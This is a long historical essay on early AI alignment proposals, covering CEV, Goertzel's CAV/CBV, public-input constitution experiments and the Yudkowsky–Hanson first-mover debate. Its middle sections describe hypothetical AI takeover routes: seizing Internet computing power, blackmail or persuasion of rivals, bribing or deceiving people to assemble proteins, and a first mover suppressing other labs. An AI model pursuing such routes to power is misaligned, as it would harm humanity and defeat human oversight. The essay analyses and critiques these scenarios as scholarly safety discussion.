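People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI. He thought the AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, but that well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital were much more likely to cause a disaster of this kind first. He then imagined unusually careful terrorists who could solve the technical problems and were afraid of making a moral mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice that he might accept and that they could follow too, such as extrapolating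 what all of humanity would want. They might even welcome this if they expect that people who knew more would all turn to Islam.

Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky would remove the adviser's own name from any advice he received, so nobody else could gain by backing a claim like Dennis's.

The argument is most persuasive to people who expect the extrapolation to prove them right, or who care more about fairness than about winning. A government that suspects humanity would reject its values on reflection still has a reason to fight. Rivals would also have to trust that the programmers were running CEV, and Yudkowsky offered no way to check. He admitted he didn't know whether two careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

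He also tried to stop people arguing about what CEV would decide, because he thought such arguments were a fun distraction from the technical work. People had to donate to the Singularity Institute to speculate about it on the SL4 mailing list. A $10 donation bought 48 hours, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems for free. The joke had a drawback, because most people outside the field would care more about what the AI was going to do to them than about how it decided.

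### Hibbard on politics before the AI exists

Hibbard thought CEV improved on the institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on the undefined words he had criticized in 2003. His main complaint, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), was that it ignored everything that would happen before the AI existed. The plan depended on a small institute finishing ahead of technology companies such as Microsoft and Google, as well as the American military and the government of Japan. If the institute managed that, Hibbard still expected the American government to seize the work, as he had warned in 2003. This time he cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, officials threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicized the work, though the government later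 more or less gave up such efforts.

Hibbard also asked what would happen if CEV failed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to shut down safely if it found no coherent wishes, but that would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. This is a serious gap, because only some form of politics could protect people from those other projects. Hibbard doubted that the institute's supporters could win a political fight by then, because voters would be enjoying the benefits of increasingly intelligent machines.

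If CEV gave an unacceptable answer, Yudkowsky's fallback was for the programmers to extrapolate from an idealized human or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. But this would do nothing about rival projects, and the programmers could no longer claim that the goals came from everyone alive.

Hibbard also objected that CEV calculates a "final" volition, although human history has never had a final state. He partly misread the proposal, since Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point and expected people to move to direct voting once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The two designs still differed, because Hibbard wanted the AI to keep learning from living people's reactions, while CEV could, at least at first, overrule those reactions with predicted ones.

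### Who counts as humanity

The initial dynamic would draw on the billions of people alive when it started, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. Neither chimpanzees nor people born later would have a say in that decision.

Infants pose a different problem, which Yudkowsky raised when explaining why he would not simply grant each individual their own wish. A six-month-old has no desire to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated the baby's mind in isolation might turn it into what he called a "super-infant". He had the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want to be rescued as others would understand rescue. A collective decision could protect all of them. It could also hand control to individuals later, whereas a system that began with individual wishes would have no way to revise the rules about how individuals affect one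 another.

But a collective decision can also be cruel. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of people cared about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or rewrite the dynamic to exclude the 20%. He called this "a real possibility".

Christian Rovner wrote to Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable that the majority might be able to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who added a bill of rights would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights to whatever replaced the initial dynamic. Until then, the only protection was the Last Judge, who could say no. He also rejected Samantha Atkins's suggestion that the wisest people might have a better vision than the majority, because the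 programmers would then have to decide who was wise.

Yudkowsky presented this as a choice between letting humanity decide and letting the programmers decide. Programmers also have options in between, such as borrowing rights that other people have already negotiated. When Anthropic wrote principles for its Claude models in 2023, it drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company still chose which rights to borrow, but it didn't have to invent them.

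### Whether people's wishes would agree

Yudkowsky had two main reasons to expect some agreement. First, people often disagree because they are wrong about a fact, haven't thought a problem through or are acting on impulses they would rather not have. Extrapolation should remove many of these disagreements. Second, he thought hostile wishes tend to cancel out while kind ones reinforce each other. For example, the mutual hatred of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel out, but Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's love for everyone would add up.

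The AI might not need much detail to find this agreement. It could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support some measure without being able to predict any one person's view. Yudkowsky also let it try different distances of extrapolation and two orders for the steps to find a coherent answer, but it was not to force one if it still found none.

Predicting people in detail raises another difficulty, because a sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be conscious. If the AI had to avoid creating such models, its predictions might be less accurate or systematically biased. Yudkowsky had no solution and suggested asking him again in a year.

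Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, saw no strong reason to think people's wishes would converge. They pointed out that equally intelligent people can have very different ethics because they had their experiences in a different order and grew up with different assumptions. They also doubted that, even if the wishes did converge, the result would reflect human needs in any way people could understand.

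The comparison with a laser explains why general goodwill might survive when feuds cancel out, but not why people who wish everyone well would agree about how much liberty to give up for safety. Nobody can test whether they would agree without something like the proposed AI. CEV is more plausible if it only has to find a few emergency measures, such as preventing human extinction, and Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them.

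### Goertzel's alternatives

Goertzel objected to extrapolation itself. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010), he rewrote the story about Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. Fred says he loves her because she is smart and sexy, but unconsciously she reminds him of his mother. If Fred became the person he hopes to be, the attraction would disgust him, so by the same reasoning his volition is not to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted in this way. He also thought that part of what makes Fred human is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

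The example shows that the AI has to decide which of a person's motives to count, and many people would want to make that decision themselves. It doesn't show that CEV would stop the wedding, since Yudkowsky wanted CEV to set a few background rules, not to manage people's lives.

Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition or CAV, starts from the goals and beliefs people have now. The AI looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs.

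Suppose two people want to ban fishing in a lake because they think the fish are dying out, and a third wants to keep fishing. A survey finds plenty of fish. A rule that allows fishing while stocks stay healthy is consistent and simple, fits the evidence, and is fairly close to what all three want. The AI can find this rule without predicting what sort of people they will become.

CAV leaves many choices open, including how to calculate the average, how to weigh the four criteria and what counts as evidence. Goertzel considered this a strength, and suspected that a precise description of CEV would reveal just as many. He also thought that programmers could already try a simple version of CAV on software agents. In experiments with an automated reasoning system, he had found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time could lead far from the original beliefs, even when a consistent set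 lay close to them. This is a reason to be careful with any method that improves a mind step by step, although CEV is a different process from the one he tested.

The disadvantage is that CAV keeps more of people's faults. A prejudice that most people share would count as similar to their values, and evidence would remove it only if it depended on a false belief. Goertzel accepted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side, and suggested using the views people hold in a reflective mood. Ed Porter, who commented on the post, noticed that the four criteria did not cover how much each goal matters to the person who holds it. CEV had allowed for this by giving more weight to stronger wishes.

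By 2012 Goertzel preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), because people had taken "aggregated" to mean that he wanted an average. Goertzel and Pitt described a blend as a new whole that keeps the essential parts of different views, and each side has to agree that the blend contains enough of its own view. Their model was a method used in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents meet to work through possible futures in detail.

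People would therefore do much of what CEV leaves to a machine, and they could reject the result, so they would have a real part in choosing the AI's goals. But it is hard to imagine billions of people having conversations like these, and if every side has to be satisfied, one stubborn side can block agreement. Goertzel and Pitt recognized that the Internet mostly encourages short exchanges between people who already agree, and that few citizens have time to debate every policy. They suggested that an AI could act on a profile of each person's beliefs and involve the person when an issue was contentious.

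### Projects that ask people

CEV would consult a model of humanity rather than ask people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

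Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

They then divided the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, and scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers had set the cutoff to give 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles.

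*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needs more than a majority to pass. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement. Then 80% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. The method resembles Yudkowsky's idea of coherence in that strong opposition counts for more than in a simple vote. But it protects only minorities large enough to affect one of the two groups' votes, and it does not measure how strongly anyone feels.

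Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The two models differed modestly in behavior. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics the researchers tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

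The researchers also made many decisions themselves. They chose the opening statements, the scoring method and the cutoff, and rewrote the winning statements as training instructions. They dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because their training method could not give it that ability. When two principles conflicted, they left the model to work out which mattered more.

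In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the public's list as a whole for its products. The company kept the final decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that under the constitution Anthropic wrote in 2026, the company's own instructions take precedence over those of the businesses and individuals who use Claude.

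For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI recruited a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not vote on rules. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

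The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which might partly explain the agreement, so the 80% is not a clean measure of support for the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered risks that the participants had not been asked to think about, such as whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It did not show the participants the final proposals. The study changed some of the written rules, but OpenAI did not report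 how much this affected the behavior of the models people use.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that public feedback of this kind will help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. "Control" is too strong a word, because the company can reject the public's answers. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), the company explained that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct the models.

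A smaller experiment in November 2026 came closer to Goertzel and Pitt's idea of acting on a profile of each person's beliefs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that debated policy on behalf of 746 people. Such agents could join far more discussions than the people they represent have time for, including ones that depend on information a company can't make public.

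Most participants would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to a process in which they gave their opinions to a single AI model. On a scale where that process scores 0 and taking part in person scores 100, the agents score 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences they represented. They also had more influence when they were instructed to be long-winded or less cooperative, so people who know how to instruct an agent could gain more than an equal share of power.

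These projects all record what people think now or after a fairly short discussion. They can't show what humanity would want if it knew much more, so they don't test CEV's central claim. But participants can object if the researchers get their views wrong, which nobody could do on behalf of an extrapolated self.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give the public more than an advisory role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that a citizens' assembly could slow the development of dangerous AI if it represented the diversity of humanity and was independent of AI companies and national governments. Her proposal is more about overseeing those who build AI than choosing an AI's goals. The assembly would still need governments or companies to carry out its decisions.

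## The argument that one small project could decide the outcome (2006–2008)

CEV assumed that one AI would be in a position to act for all of humanity. Yudkowsky (2006) gave his reasons for expecting this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He completed a draft in August 2006, and the chapter came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). In a section on strategy, he explained why he would rather put his effort into a single project than into a political movement.

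### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk according to how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single person or small group can wreck it by refusing. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters, its legislators or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

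He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to build a movement, but he warned that history books focus on the movements that made a difference and skip the far larger number that didn't. He considered local strategies the most plausible in most cases. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but "vastly easier" than achieving global political change.

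That is true, but it leaves open what the $100 million would buy. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky doubted that a sudden large increase in funding would help. He expected that if the Gates Foundation offered large grants for Friendly AI, scientists would rewrite their proposals to sound relevant without becoming interested in the problem. He preferred to support talented young researchers for several years at a time. He described much the same plan in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, he said, so the institute should gather and fund people who could work out the theory.

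The kind of strategy that can succeed depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do. Yudkowsky described four scenarios, each based on two assumptions.

| Scenario | Assumptions | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones. | Most projects build Friendly AI. |
| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unFriendly ones. | At least one project builds Friendly AI. |
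| Difficult local | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly. If it is Friendly, it can keep people safe from later AIs. | The first project past the threshold builds Friendly AI. |
| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to stop it. No AI can stop people from building more AIs. | Nobody ever builds an unFriendly AI powerful enough to do this. |

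In the majoritarian scenario, Yudkowsky thought the kind of law he had opposed in 2001 could be useful. A legislature could require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness, or penalize them if their AIs caused damage. Some projects would still make mistakes, but society would survive them, as it survived most crimes before anyone had nuclear or biological weapons. The easy local scenario might apply if institutions could reliably tell which AIs were Friendly and give those AIs power that people could take back.

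### Why the first AI might settle the outcome

If a single badly designed AI could kill everyone, an agreement among most researchers or most countries would fail as soon as one of the others went ahead. Yudkowsky compared building one AI after another to dealing cards from a deck, because sooner or later somebody deals the ace of clubs. Building AIs that deliberately stay below some level of ability would help only if they could defeat more powerful AIs or stop people from building them. On this argument, an early AI has to be powerful enough to end the danger, and it has to be Friendly. Somebody therefore has to get Friendliness right only once, but on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

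Yudkowsky used the term "first-mover effect" for cases in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. For example, an AI might improve itself so quickly that it reached superintelligence within weeks, before any other project began to do the same. Or one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its rival, develop nanotechnology six hours before it, and use that lead to disable the rival's research. An AI might also take over the Internet's computing power, keep other AIs out, and then slow down competing projects through economic pressure, blackmail or persuasion. He considered humans a first mover too, because chimpanzees were only slightly behind but humans ended up with all the technology.

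The first example depends on what Yudkowsky called criticality, a term from nuclear physics. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. A tiny difference in *k* can determine whether the process stops or keeps growing. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, each round produces slightly more improvements than the last, and the number per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds.

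The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. If each round took a second, the rounds would double in size in about 19 minutes. If each took a day, doubling would take more than three years, which would give rivals and governments plenty of time to react. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depended on short rounds as well as a *k* above 1.

He had other reasons to expect a jump. He thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which seems large to people, was a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so an AI might cross it quickly. Human ancestors became much more capable even though the selection pressure on their genes was roughly steady. A sufficiently competent AI might also suddenly acquire far more hardware. These are reasons to think a jump is possible. He considered one likely, but admitted that he could not calculate the probability.

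A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (*Book review*, 2008) found some of his claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. But the reviewer added that the argument only needs the first mover to have an important advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. This is a fair reading of the third example, since an AI that controlled a scarce resource would not need to act quickly.

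### What if there is no jump?

Yudkowsky argued that if no sharp jump happened, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and the work done for the harder case would still be useful. He repeated his 2001 argument that a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. But a plan for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if the first mover decided everything.

A point Yudkowsky made in the same chapter weakens this fallback. He thought majoritarian strategies take decades, so if people waited to see whether a jump would occur before starting a political movement, they might already have AIs that could do great harm and none of the laws or institutions needed to control them. The technical research would still be useful in the slow case, but somebody else would have had to do the political work in the meantime.

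He also wrote that whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe is no more subject to human decision than the speed of light. This is too strong. In one of his own examples, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the proteins and mail them to someone the AI has bribed or deceived into mixing them. A law requiring laboratories to screen their orders would make that route harder, and people can also secure their computers. Such measures might not stop a superintelligence, but they could raise the level of ability a single AI would need to threaten everyone.

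A Friendly first mover also might not be able to protect anyone. Yudkowsky thought the hopeless scenario, in which one AI can destroy humanity but no AI can prevent the next one, was unlikely. A few paragraphs later, discussing nanotechnology, he observed that weapons tend to need less sophistication than defenses against them. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. If this is also true of AI, a Friendly AI would have to stop people from building hostile AIs rather than wait for an attack.

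An AI that did this would hold power over every laboratory and government in the world, even if it left everything else alone. Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* warns of "first-strike instability", in which rivals who believe that one AI is about to take over have a reason to attack first. CEV was supposed to remove this motive by giving everyone a share in the AI's goals, but that would work only if the rivals believed the promise. So even if a local strategy needs only one group to build the AI, it still depends on everyone else not interfering.

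### Hanson's case for shared progress

In late 2008, Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's case for a single decisive project on a blog they shared, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others, and it plans to keep the best improvements to itself. It will wait until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, then suddenly enter them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

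The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. They had a long head start on one of the century's most powerful technologies and used their own inventions in their work. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that showing them a modern computer would have helped much. He argued that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

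Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Its lead tends to be larger if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, or if competitors use the same standards or own shares in one another. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and factory owners did not displace their rivals nearly as completely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected this to continue.

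In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, a post from December 5, 2008, he separated two worries. One is how the winners of a race to build AI will treat the losers. He thought the inequality would usually be tolerable, and that projects could reduce it by sharing information or buying shares in each other. The other is whether the AI will turn on its makers. He thought the makers already had strong reasons to be careful, and that failure would mostly come from misjudging how much control they had. He still saw some grounds for regulation, because a project might gain most of the benefit from success without bearing all the harm from a disaster.

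Yudkowsky answered that he was mainly worried about the product. Hanson replied that the danger came from the most biased project leaders. He argued that if all of them took the risk seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down by roughly the right amount. He suggested that institutions such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might do more to correct their bias than designing a solution and advertising it.

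This partly supports Yudkowsky's position. If one AI can cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the most reckless leader, and more competitors make it more likely that at least one will be very reckless. Hanson's argument is reassuring only if the other projects, or ordinary institutions, can contain the failure.

In *Shared AI Wins*, posted the next day, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's argument that AIs would be too different in design to exchange knowledge, so each would have to improve largely on its own. Yudkowsky had pointed out that nobody sold a package of knowledge that would work in both a chess program and a program for finding patterns in data. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and later converge on a few standards, and that people who stay with unusual designs then fall behind because they can't use what everyone else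 is making.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed with all the conditions on Hanson's list and added several of his own. One was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He focused mostly on recursivity, differences in how the competitors were designed, and advantages that build up from earlier wins. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but the people who designed the next tools still had the same brains. An AI that redesigned its own mind would be improving the mind that did the designing.

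Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why an AI would build on its own successes more than a human team does. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would. If most progress in AI comes from many small discoveries, a clever program in one laboratory will still have to wait for everyone else to make them. But if the program can make those discoveries itself, Engelbart's example is a poor guide to what will happen.

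Yudkowsky also questioned the history, asking how Engelbart differed from the two cases in which he thought a takeover of the world had succeeded. He said he did not mean farming or industry. He saw no reason to expect an innovation clearly larger than farming to have a smaller effect. Both men had very few examples. Hanson's came from competition between groups of humans, which may not apply to AI, while those Yudkowsky favored took place over millions of years and involved no businesses, patents or published research.

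He objected to the assumption that a dominant AI must be unFriendly. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it didn't "run around killing people or telling them what to do". But his first mover would at least have to tell people not to build a hostile AI, and many people would consider that a large exception.

### How far ahead the leading companies are

No company today is far enough ahead of its rivals to resemble UberTool. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available, and competitors have quickly matched new methods. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming.

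This supports Hanson's view that competitors would stay close, as does the way they have kept up with each other. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and others built on it. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while developing their own models, which is the kind of shared ownership Hanson had in mind. Companies can also copy some of a rival's abilities through "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of the rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this to their models.

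Yudkowsky was correct that nobody can simply take a skill out of one AI and install it in a different one. But distillation lets a competitor train its own AI on examples of the first one's output, so skills can still spread between projects, as Hanson expected.

The evidence is less favorable to Hanson's idea of a large community of builders. A handful of companies lead the field, partly because of the cost of computers. Much of the information in their models comes from text that millions of people wrote, but each company could gather that text without the writers' cooperation. Unlike the resource in Yudkowsky's third example, text remains available to others after one company uses it. A computer chip can't do two companies' work at the same time, so a project that controlled most of the world's chips would have a more lasting advantage.

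A small lead doesn't refute the first-mover argument either. The lead only has to be longer than the time the first AI needs to become unstoppable after crossing the threshold. A two-month lead is enough if the AI needs two weeks, but if it needs a year, the nearest rival will cross the same threshold with ten months to spare. In Yudkowsky's protein example, the winning margin was six hours. Published test scores can measure the lead but not the time the AI would need, and they may understate the lead because companies have stronger unreleased models.

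Two episodes are somewhat closer to the events he imagined. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's structure, and by July 2021 a university team had published a program nearly as accurate. Neither program led to the kind of nanotechnology described in the example. AlphaFold could not plan or pursue goals, so this shows only that solving protein structure was not decisive by itself.

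In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking, and gave them access so they could secure their software. It released a model of the same class to the public in June. Anthropic's lead in one dangerous skill did not decide the outcome of AI development, though the company was not trying to use that lead to stop its competitors.

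Because so few companies lead AI development, agreement between them might be easier than Yudkowsky's three categories suggest. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could not simply agree to pause. If each participant in an agreement is 95% likely to keep it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is about 81% with four participants and less than 1% with a hundred. But four companies could not maintain a pause on their own for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. They would eventually need governments to restrain everyone else. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy, although he later called for an international halt to advanced AI.

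### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement was mostly a prediction in 2008, and it has now begun. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August.

This weakens the comparison with Engelbart's team, since his mouse never led any of his research. It also supports Yudkowsky's premise that an AI can help make its successor, but a sudden jump would take much more than that. As a rough guide, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few percent, which may also be the hardest part.

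The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. The share of the work also isn't an estimate of *k*, because an AI could do all of a company's research while each discovery still made the next one harder.

UberTool planned to hide its tools until it could take over, whereas Anthropic sells Claude to the public, including to people who work on competing products. This spreads the gains from faster research, as Hanson expected. But a company might keep a much better research system for its own use, particularly if the system's next improvement was worth more than the revenue from selling it. A lead of a few months could then grow.

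The difficult local strategy depends on two assumptions that nobody has tested yet. The first is that an AI with the abilities Yudkowsky described could overpower humanity, and the second is that a Friendly AI could stop every other project from building an AI that could do so.

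## Ben Goertzel and the case for open-source AGI (2008–2012)

The Singularity Institute had dropped its own open-source plan by 2001, but in 2008 it joined Goertzel's company Novamente in providing the first money for OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI from code that anyone could read and change. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute, though by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

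*Project details for OpenCog* (ferrouswheel, 2009) described OpenCog as a common platform on which scientists and programmers could build and share AI programs. The project's long-term aims included tools for AGI safety. Its central component was the AtomSpace, a shared store of knowledge that separate programs for reasoning, learning and language could use. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, Google paid eleven students to write code for OpenCog in the summer of 2008, and 30 people came to a developers' meeting that October. For comparison, Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had imagined a thousand volunteers.

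The partnership with the institute soon faded. Goertzel dated the change to when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. By 2012 the institute preferred closed development, and the two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should try to build AGI before someone could prove it would be Friendly.

### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel wrote about his AGI work on his blog in 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One told him that continuing without being 100% sure of safety was equivalent to committing the Holocaust. In October he responded with an essay, also published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of safety, or something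 close to one, will very probably end the human race.

He could not find the argument written out anywhere, so he put it together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level.
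4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably end in disaster.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the others. Human values have changed over the centuries and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to go badly. He thought researchers would learn more by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying how they behaved.

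He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He suspected that any intelligent system that could run on the computing power available would be partly unpredictable.

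These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is highly likely, but a much smaller chance of disaster would still matter. If there is a 20% chance of a hard takeoff and a 50% chance that a hard takeoff would go badly, the overall risk is 10%, which is more than anyone would accept from a power station. Goertzel's decision to go ahead therefore depended on what he thought would happen without AGI. People were dying every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he joked that if the Scary Idea's supporters could accuse him of mass murder, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother. Other dangerous technologies were also advancing, and he suspected that humans could not manage them without AGI's help.

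Readers of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, discussed the essay in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One commenter argued that very intelligent beings need empathy, because an AI that exploits people gives up endless gains from cooperating with them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading.

Vladimir Nesov replied that this principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, but a powerful AI could also turn them into something else. Suppose trading with a town is worth 3 units to the AI, ignoring it is worth nothing, and replacing it with machines is worth 100. An AI that doesn't care about the townspeople will replace them. This is a strong argument against expecting an AI's self-interest to protect humans, but a weaker one against Goertzel, who thought only that intelligence might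 bring some sense of connection with other minds, and said he was not terribly certain of it.

AI has so far developed more as Goertzel expected. Its abilities have grown over years instead of days, researchers learn about its behavior largely by experiment, and models have learned a good deal about human values from examples, without a formal definition. Nobody has proved that any leading model is safe. But the institute feared an AI that could improve itself too fast for anyone to correct, and we can't conclude from experience with weaker systems that such an AI would be safe.

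### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt assumed that nobody can guarantee the behavior of beings far more intelligent than humans, but they thought builders could still make AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. They proposed nine measures for doing so, though they did not think anyone could estimate how much these would help.

In the first two measures, they treated ethics as something an AI has to develop gradually. Human ethics, they argued, uses several kinds of memory. Someone who finds a lost wallet may remember losing one, reason about what is fair, and hand it in partly from habit. They thought an AI should be able to combine these abilities, and that people should teach it in stages, because an AI that has not yet learned to share will get little from a lecture on justice. In OpenCog's case, human players would teach the AI in a game world. It would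 learn from their praise and criticism, and from watching how they treated one another.

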